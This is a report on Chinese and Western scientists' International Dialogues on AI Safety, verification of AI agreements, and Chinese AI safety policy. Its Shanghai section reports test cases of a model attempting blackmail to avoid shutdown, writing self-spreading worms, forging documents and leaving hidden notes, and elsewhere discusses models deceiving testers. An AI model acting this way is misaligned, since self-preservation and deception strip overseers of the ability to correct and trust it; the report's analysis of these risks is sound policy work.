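| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Countries gather evidence by spying | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Using several methods would make cheating harder, because a country would have to get around all of them. Countries could start fairly soon with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering, although nobody knows how well these would work for AI. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified with the technical methods, but they expect that cheats could evade those methods until research advances substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes research in the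 field as being at an early stage.

The inspections themselves would create risks. An inspector who visits a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival country that helped design the equipment might hide a flaw in it so that it could fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Baker and colleagues also want strict limits on what inspectors can see, and approval from several parties before anyone uses the system to enforce a rule.

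Verification tools would support an agreement to test or limit powerful models better than a general promise to share research. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had tested a particular model before releasing it widely, though they would still need to know whether the test was any good. Checking chips would do little to reveal whether scientists had withheld an important safety finding.

Rivals can begin developing verification tools together without fully trusting each other. If both sides help design a tool, both have more reason to believe its results. This makes verification a sensible early choice for joint research, provided that neither side relies on the tools before outsiders have tried hard to defeat them. The scientists at the Venice dialogue also wanted governments to fund these tools.

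### The Pugwash conferences

Supporters of the International Dialogues look to the Cold War for a precedent. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* opens its account of the Venice dialogue with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to come together and warn the world about nuclear weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in the comparison.

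The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, held in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War continued to meet for decades, often to discuss arms control. In 1995 the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

Pugwash shows that scientists from hostile countries can keep up useful contact even when their governments deeply distrust each other. It gives much weaker evidence that such meetings change what governments do. Participants discussed limits on nuclear tests before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but governments had other reasons to sign, including the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before. Nuclear arsenals also kept growing until the mid-1980s.

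Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded the right officials could influence the whole programme. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so scientists now have to persuade company executives as well. Joint research is also harder to arrange than arms control talks because it may require access to models, data and computers.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer model for that kind of research. American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking treaty compliance, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the work with helping to advance arms control. An AI version might let each side try its monitoring equipment in the other's data centres. Scientists could design the experiment, but they would need governments and companies to grant access.

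## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed in the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced five joint statements between October 2023 and April 2026. In each, Chinese and Western signatories treat dangerous AI as a shared problem and ask governments to impose checks on the most powerful systems. Most of their requests concern policy, which the Singapore Consensus leaves out, although several scientists worked on both the statements and the Consensus.

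### Who runs the dialogues?

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project within FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on Safe AI Forum's board. A local partner usually helps host the meetings, as the Beijing Academy of AI did in March 2024.

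The forum takes no money from companies that develop AI, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Refusing company money avoids one conflict of interest, but employees of Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI have signed statements from the dialogues.

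### How does a meeting become a statement?

The dialogues last two to four days. In Venice, the scientists spent the first day discussing warning thresholds, safety institutes, verification and international governance, and based their statement on those discussions. Policymakers joined them on the second day. In London, the participants drafted and signed a text within three days.

The organisers do not explain who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements. The Venice statement is long and technical, so someone probably prepared much of it beforehand.

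Not everyone who attends a dialogue signs its statement. According to Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 experts attended the Oxford meeting, and only some of them signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers are.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements do not always match. In the English text from Oxford, developers must satisfy regulators that a system is safe, while in the Chinese text they must also obtain the regulators' approval. In the English version of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR published alongside it, has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version gives a source for its figures.

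### Oxford, October 2023: a third of research spending

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text of the resulting statement. The 19 signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that AI may threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades".

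The scientists' main research request was for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The signatories did not explain why they chose a third. They also did not say what counts as safety research, so a company could move towards the target by relabelling existing work.

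The rest of the statement was about policy. Governments were to:

- require people to register the creation, sale or use of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents
- require independent audits of the most advanced models
- define red lines, and make sure that any system that crosses one can be shut down quickly, along with all its copies

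Shutting down every copy of an open-weight model is nearly impossible. Registration would help officials find some copies, but someone who wanted to misuse one would have little reason to register it.

### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

The Oxford signatories had asked for red lines without drawing any. The 24 people who signed in Beijing five months later proposed five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

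| Red line | What the signatories wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention |
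| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines |

Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the one against deception. Regulators would rely mainly on tests to learn whether a system had crossed a red line, and those tests would be useless if the system could reliably fool the testers.

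Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a model that could attack a bank would cross the line on cyberattacks even if it never did so. The exception is the power-seeking line, which concerns only what a system does. Several lines also depend on words that need a definition, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The signatories recognised this and asked for research on turning the lines into tests before any system came close to crossing them.

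The scientists agreed that developers should bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register large models and training runs and adopt rules that meet a common global standard. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

The market rule is the closest the signatories came to an enforcement mechanism. It would put real pressure on small countries, but the United States and China would be much harder to exclude because other countries depend on their markets and technology. The statement also does not name anyone to conduct the audit.

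The Beijing signatories repeated the request for a third of research budgets. They also called for visiting-researcher programmes and more safety conferences, which scientists could start organising without a treaty.

### Venice, September 2024: safety as a global public good

The 31 signatories in Venice asked governments to treat AI safety as a global public good. The English text from Oxford had already used that phrase, but the Chinese version used a looser expression meaning "common interest". The Chinese version of the Venice statement used the economists' term for a public good.

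In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories made three proposals. They wanted governments to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition to build more capable AI.

The most ambitious proposal was for emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international system that could prevent anyone from developing models that pose a global catastrophic risk.

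Under the second proposal, a safety assurance framework, the checks would become stricter as a model became more capable:

1. Governments set early-warning thresholds, which a model reaches before it is able to cross a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. The developer of a model above them submits a safety case, and independent auditors check it. Governments could also require outside experts to approve it before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
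4. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model. Automatic checks could shut it down if someone uses it in a setting that the safety case does not cover.

The signatories wanted a safety case to be a quantitative analysis that could convince the scientific community. Researchers had no method for producing one for the most advanced models, so if governments had enforced this standard strictly, they might have stopped the release of those models altogether.

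The remaining proposal was for governments, philanthropists and companies to pay into global funds for independent research on safety and verification, so that countries could check what developers and other countries told them about their systems. The funds were to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This wording replaced the earlier target of a third, leaving no figure against which to measure a government's progress.

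### Shanghai, July 2025: systems that already resist control

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The dialogue focused on deception by AI systems and the possibility that they could escape human control.

The 32 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in Physics. He had also signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference, calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus".

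The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They also warned of growing evidence that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape human control.

They supported the claim about existing systems with several examples and case studies. Developers and outside testers had published many such results by then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* describes two well-known ones. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that a new model, after learning during a safety test that it faced shutdown, had tried to blackmail its creator over an extramarital affair. Apollo Research found the model trying to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself.

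The signatories claimed only that "some" current systems behave this way, and a few well-documented results like these are enough to support that. But testers often design such situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the results do not show how often a model would act this way in ordinary use. Extrapolating from these tests to a future escape is a prediction that depends on how capable later models become and how much control methods improve.

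The signatories then made three requests, which the organisers and Concordia AI both summarise.

The scientists wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers of advanced models. Developers would have to rigorously evaluate their models, attack them to find flaws, and monitor them before and after release. Many developers were already doing some of this voluntarily, so the scientists were asking for policy to make it mandatory. The proposal also needs research into better tests.

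The signatories also asked the international community to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The Beijing signatories had already listed lines that AI should not cross, so the main change was the emphasis on verification. Governments would need to agree on the lines and create the body, while researchers would need to work out how to check compliance.

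That research is difficult because the red lines concern how a model behaves, which inspectors cannot learn by monitoring chips and electricity use. To find out whether a model deceives people, an inspector needs access to the model and a test that the model does not recognise as a test.

The third request was for investment in AI that is safe by design, meaning that engineers build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished system. This is the statement's clearest request for research, and it overlaps with the Singapore Consensus's priorities on development.

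The evidence of deception makes the request for safety assurance more urgent but also harder to meet, because a model that hides its behaviour may pass the tests. Until researchers have working methods for building safe-by-design systems, governments that followed the Shanghai advice would have to rely on imperfect tests and monitoring.

Concordia AI says in its newsletter that much of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones, but that the signatories now described the risks as present instead of largely in the future. This is true of loss of control but less true of misuse, since the Oxford signatories had already written in 2023 that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models. The newsletter is not an independent view of the statement, because Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, signed it.

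### London, April 2026: a one-year warning

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, shifted its focus from AI systems that resist control to people who misuse AI. It began ten days after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Concern about biological misuse was also widespread. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California that month to discuss how AI may affect biological and nuclear weapons.

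The London signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They used "non-state actors" to mean individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that want to misuse AI and are able to. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole.

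The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. According to the statement, AI systems had gone in two years from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. For practical work, the signatories said only that models could help non-experts with some steps as of mid-2025, which fits the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

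Their requests were the most detailed of the series:

| Purpose | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each leading AI country builds its own capacity to test models for attack capabilities | The same for biological capabilities, with early access for the authorities |
| Release | A legal agreement sets thresholds that trigger testing and, if necessary, delay | Only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until defences improve |
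| Safeguards | Trusted defenders get early access, and users of the most dangerous models prove their identity | Developers filter dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models |
| Sharing information | Countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks | Companies share their best practices |
| Protecting the targets | Governments secure critical infrastructure and replace outdated software | Countries require DNA makers to screen orders, and invest in detecting and containing outbreaks |

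Most of these were requests for policy or engineering. The main research requests were for better safeguards on open-weight models, including tests of whether data filtering works on full-size commercial models. The signatories accepted that filtering alone is not a lasting solution, but hoped it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers developed something stronger.

The forecast runs until April 2027, and the evidence since London mostly supports its direction. In a July white paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) cites an estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete without human intervention was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. The estimate in late 2025 had been eight months. Over a year, the faster rate would multiply the length by about 5.9 (2^(12/4.7)) and the slower rate by about 2.8 (2^(12/8)).

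Criminals also need access to a capable model, and developers can restrict access to their best ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. If the same lag applies to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview could become available for anyone to download between July 2026 and April 2027, within the forecast period.

An attacker with a capable model may still fail, because defenders can use similar models to repair their software first and many attacks also require planning and patience. The forecast will also be hard to score, because the signatories did not specify which state-level capabilities they meant.

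The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The two governments have since begun talks on AI safety. Experts who spoke to Lim and Kok thought cybersecurity and crisis communication were promising subjects for cooperation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the two presidents discussed AI during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September 2026.

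None of this shows that the London statement influenced the talks. Each government had its own reasons for talking, and former American officials told Chow the meetings would give the US government insight into China's progress and weaknesses. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country still saw the other as the problem.

### What changed between Oxford and London?

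Over successive meetings, the signatories came to describe the risks as closer. In Oxford they wrote of an existential risk in the coming decades, and in Beijing of risks within our lifetimes. In Venice they thought catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In London they forecast serious damage within a year.

These dates refer to different dangers, so they do not form a single timeline. The London forecast is about people using AI for attacks. Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, but it appears in the London text mostly as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The two statements are compatible, since the Shanghai signatories also placed an actual escape in the future.

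| Statement | Main danger | When the signatories expected it | Main research request | Main policy request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Misuse soon, existential risk within decades | A third of AI research spending for safety | Registration, audits and shutdown powers |
| Beijing 2024 | The same, divided into five red lines | Within our lifetimes | Tests for the red lines, and again a third of spending | Common rules, with market access as the incentive |
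| Venice 2024 | The same | At any time | Global funds for safety and verification research | Emergency agreements and audited safety cases |
| Shanghai 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Resistance to control already, escape in the future | Systems that are safe by design | Safety assurance and verifiable red lines |
| London 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Cyberattacks within a year, biological misuse later | Safeguards for open-weight models | Testing before release, access controls and DNA screening |

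The requests became more practical, though not more precise in every respect. The London signatories named specific defences, such as DNA screening and programming languages that prevent common memory errors. But the only firm spending target, a third of research budgets, does not appear in the Venice or London texts.

The signatories also asked for fewer new international institutions over time. In Beijing they wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and in Venice and Shanghai they wanted an international body to coordinate countries' safety work. In London they relied mainly on national testing, information sharing and existing organisations such as Interpol. The change may reflect the American government's open hostility to global AI governance by then. It may also reflect the London meeting's subject, since governments already have agencies for cybersecurity and public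 health.

Some of what the London signatories described came close to the red lines drawn in Beijing, although they did not mention red lines. The Beijing signatories had wanted no system to "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories reported that AI gave people "substantial" help in writing virology protocols, and that some systems could now carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks.

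These statements show why the lines needed precise tests. They do not prove that a system had crossed one, because a virology protocol is not a weapon design, and being able to carry out an attack is different from causing serious losses. Two years after Beijing, many of the same scientists believed that AI had become much more dangerous in two of the five areas, but there was still no agreed way to decide whether it had crossed a line.

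### Who signed?

Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all the first four statements, as did two of the organisers, Gleave and Fynn Heide of Safe AI Forum. The organisers' lists disagree about whether Zhang signed in Venice. All four founders signed again in London. Because the same core group kept signing, the statements are better evidence of a lasting working relationship than of five separate groups reaching similar conclusions.

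Chinese participation grew after the first meeting, and the Chinese share of signatories was highest at the two meetings in China. In the lists from IDAIS, people based at Chinese organisations and the former diplomat Fu Ying made up 4 of the 19 signatories in Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Some of these signatories held senior positions close to the state, including two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology who signed in Shanghai.

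More people from AI companies signed the statements after Oxford, starting with those from Chinese companies. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed the Shanghai one. Nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

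The signatory totals include people who ran the meetings. In Venice, four of the 31 signatories worked for Safe AI Forum, and Gleave led the organisation that housed it at the time. Organisers can properly sign a text they agree with, but their names add little evidence of outside support.

### How did the statements reach officials?

The Oxford scientists hoped to inform the governments about to meet at Bletchley. They published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, when officials had probably settled most of the declaration. The scientists' meeting had ended 11 days earlier, which left some time for private contact.

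In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company chief executives, and presented the red lines to them. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name the officials or describe any commitment, so this is evidence of little more than a friendly reception.

Policymakers joined the Venice meeting on its second day, received the statement directly and discussed how to put it into practice. The organisers do not identify the policymakers' countries. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, took part and signed the statement.

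After the Shanghai discussions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. On 24 July, while the dialogue was still under way, Hinton and Yao had also met a much more powerful politician, Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the party's Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the meeting as part of the preparations for the World AI Conference and does not mention the dialogue or its statement.

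Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised extreme risks with both men, because he spoke publicly about those risks that week. The official summaries, however, mention safety only in general terms.

The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues describe no similar presentation to American officials. That is a significant gap for a series meant to bring the two countries' positions closer, though the accounts may not cover all contact with officials, since many of the Western signatories advise governments privately. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements as examples of unofficial "track-two" dialogue between experts that has informed negotiations between governments.

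## What do Chinese scientists' signatures show about China?

Outsiders may learn more from a Chinese scientist's signature than from an American's, although it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics are a main channel for policy ideas, often advise senior leaders, and work at universities whose presidents are generally Communist Party officials. A professor in that position is unlikely to keep signing warnings about human extinction alongside foreigners if the party objects. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the state tolerates these views. To learn whether the state shares them, outsiders have to look at what the signatories' institutions and the government have done in China.

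### How close are they to the government?

The table lists the main Chinese participants in the dialogues and the Singapore Consensus. CAICT is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

| Participant | Main post | Ties to government or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua University's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024 |
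| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Former president of Baidu |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-supported laboratory that also builds AI models |
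| CAICT staff | Policy researchers and model testers | Work for a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

CAICT's staff are the closest to the government, since a ministry oversees CAICT. Xue and Fu have influence through advice and old contacts, and some of that influence predates the dialogues. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control at all times, which is almost the same as what Chinese leaders say now.

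Some signatories are as blunt in China as they are abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said of very powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

But they do not always repeat what the statements ask for. At the same conference, according to Concordia AI, Zhang suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, rather than the third that the Oxford signatories wanted. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported the higher figure at the same forum, so it was not taboo in China. Zhang may have thought that companies were more likely to accept 10%.

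Fu publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source AI a few months before she signed the Shanghai statement in 2025. She accepted that open-source systems may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her view suits China's commercial interests, since Chinese companies are strong in open-source AI, but many Western developers hold it too.

### An association for talking to foreigners

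During 2024 several Chinese groups appeared to be competing to become the country's AI safety institute. They ended up sharing the role through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025 and includes Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and others. This meant the government did not have to choose between them.

Fu said at the time that the association had government support. According to Concordia AI, the first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, at the World AI Conference in July 2025.

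The association had state backing but few resources. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's website appeared to exist only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The English version of its launch document includes a call for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version mentions early warnings but not thresholds.

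All this fits the association's diplomatic role, but its members also test models, and by 2026 their work looked more organised. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo writes that Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

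### Testing 18 models against red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's best-known safety idea is Zhou's "45-degree law", which holds that AI's safety should improve as fast as its capabilities, so that a graph of one against the other would follow the diagonal. The law is a principle rather than a measurement because nobody has a common unit for safety and capabilities.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the principle into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It covers seven dangers:

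- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI systems that carry out AI research without adequate control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each danger, testers consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A "yellow line" gives early warning and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model that stays below the yellow line, in the green zone, as long as they keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines, in the yellow zone, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development, its use or both.

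The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against the lines it had helped to draw. All of them fell in the green and yellow zones, and none crossed a red line, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). That is reassuring only if the lines are in the right places and the tests brought out the models' worst behaviour.

A separate monitoring project run by Concordia AI later produced more worrying results. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the project's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The project uses its own measures, so these results do not show that any model crossed a red line in the Shanghai framework.

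The framework has much in common with the international statements. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper behind it, proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line. The Venice signatories had proposed something similar three months earlier, but Zhou had already suggested yellow lines in July 2024, so either side may have influenced the other. The paper also presents the yellow line as an extension of safety policies at companies such as Anthropic.

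### What Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

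By July 2025 there were 22 signatories. The newcomers were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which are better known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity than for building leading AI models. The increase therefore shows wider support more than tighter control of the most powerful systems.

In the 2025 version, companies also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk settings, but the text did not define frontier risks and no longer mentioned agents or robots. Companies made a new commitment to take part in international discussions. Concordia AI's account mentions no risk thresholds like those that companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), promised at the Seoul summit to set. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but they were too general to show what any one company did.

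In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. By autumn, a few developers seemed to be going further. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Three Z.AI employees also worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

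### How CAICT ranks loss of control

CAICT allows an unusually direct comparison between signatories and their employer. Two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, which warned that some AI systems could already undermine their makers' control. Four months later, CAICT published a report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks by chatbots ranked higher, at medium, because they are much more likely.

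The two documents are compatible but differ in urgency, so the signature of someone at a state think tank does not establish the think tank's position.

CAICT was more concerned about cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT's first results that year covered AI agents on phones and other devices, and that the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Developers that expect a bad result can presumably stay away, because companies choose whether to register for the assessments and receive certificates,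 according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### What Chinese leaders have said

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. He said that humans should always control AI and called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety. He had said much the same in 2024, so the published summary of his speech is not evidence that the scientists changed his mind.

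The conference also issued a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. One of its 13 points calls on countries to assess risks, build systems for testing AI, share information about threats and invest more in making AI safe and understandable, all of which fits the Singapore Consensus. It does not mention red lines or loss of control, and it names no body to carry it out. Concordia AI notes that the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government.

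The officials who met Geoffrey Hinton around that time used similarly balanced language. Shanghai's party secretary, for example, said the city was "coordinating development with safety". In his conference speech, Hinton more vividly compared developing AI to keeping a tiger cub as a pet, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

By then, Chinese regulators had written about loss of control in more detail than the premier had. The table draws on Singer and colleagues, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) and Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

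| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership | AI brings "unprecedented risks", which call for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
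| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents from the regulator and other bodies | Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech to the World AI Conference | China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
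| September 2026 | Latest version of the framework | Recognises loss of control and biological risks from AI |

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically from AI. She cautions that "control" has many meanings in Chinese policy and that Xi may not share foreign safety researchers' worries. The conference also asked leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence" and give them guardrails, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

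Other officials put different dangers first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. The first was hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. The foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering".

### Did the scientists change policy?

Singer and colleagues credit a small group of well-connected experts with bringing international ideas about AI safety into Chinese policy over several years. Some evidence supports this. The 2024 framework's warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power match two of the red lines that scientists had presented to senior officials in Beijing six months earlier. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. In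 March 2026 the country's main AI standards body made Zhou the chair of its new working group on AI safety and CAICT's Wei Kai one of the vice-chairs.

None of this proves that the dialogues caused the change. Officials could have come across the same ideas at Bletchley, in foreign research or through their own advisers, and no public record shows who wrote the passage on self-replication. The statements MIRI collected from Chinese leaders and scientists show that they are willing to talk about AI's dangers, but are little evidence of where the policies came from.

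### Is it mainly diplomacy?

A more sceptical view is that the state supports these scientists because they give China a place in international discussions. Singer and colleagues themselves think this was probably the government's main reason for backing the association. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the party's goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that freer societies would consider parts of the state's idea of safety unsafe. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for safe AI may be thinking of censorship.

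China's leaders clearly want influence over AI abroad. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them a major Western democracy, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places. A joint initiative by 16 Chinese scientific associations in April 2026 combined safety and political aims. According to Jiang's *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (2026), the initiative lists loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" among AI's risks, but the associations also oppose "technological hegemony", a common Chinese complaint about the United States.

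Diplomacy doesn't fully explain the Chinese government's interest in AI safety, though. The regulator included loss of control in guidance for Chinese developers, and party leaders discussed AI's risks in a closed study session. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have had little reason to do either.

### Does safety come after growth?

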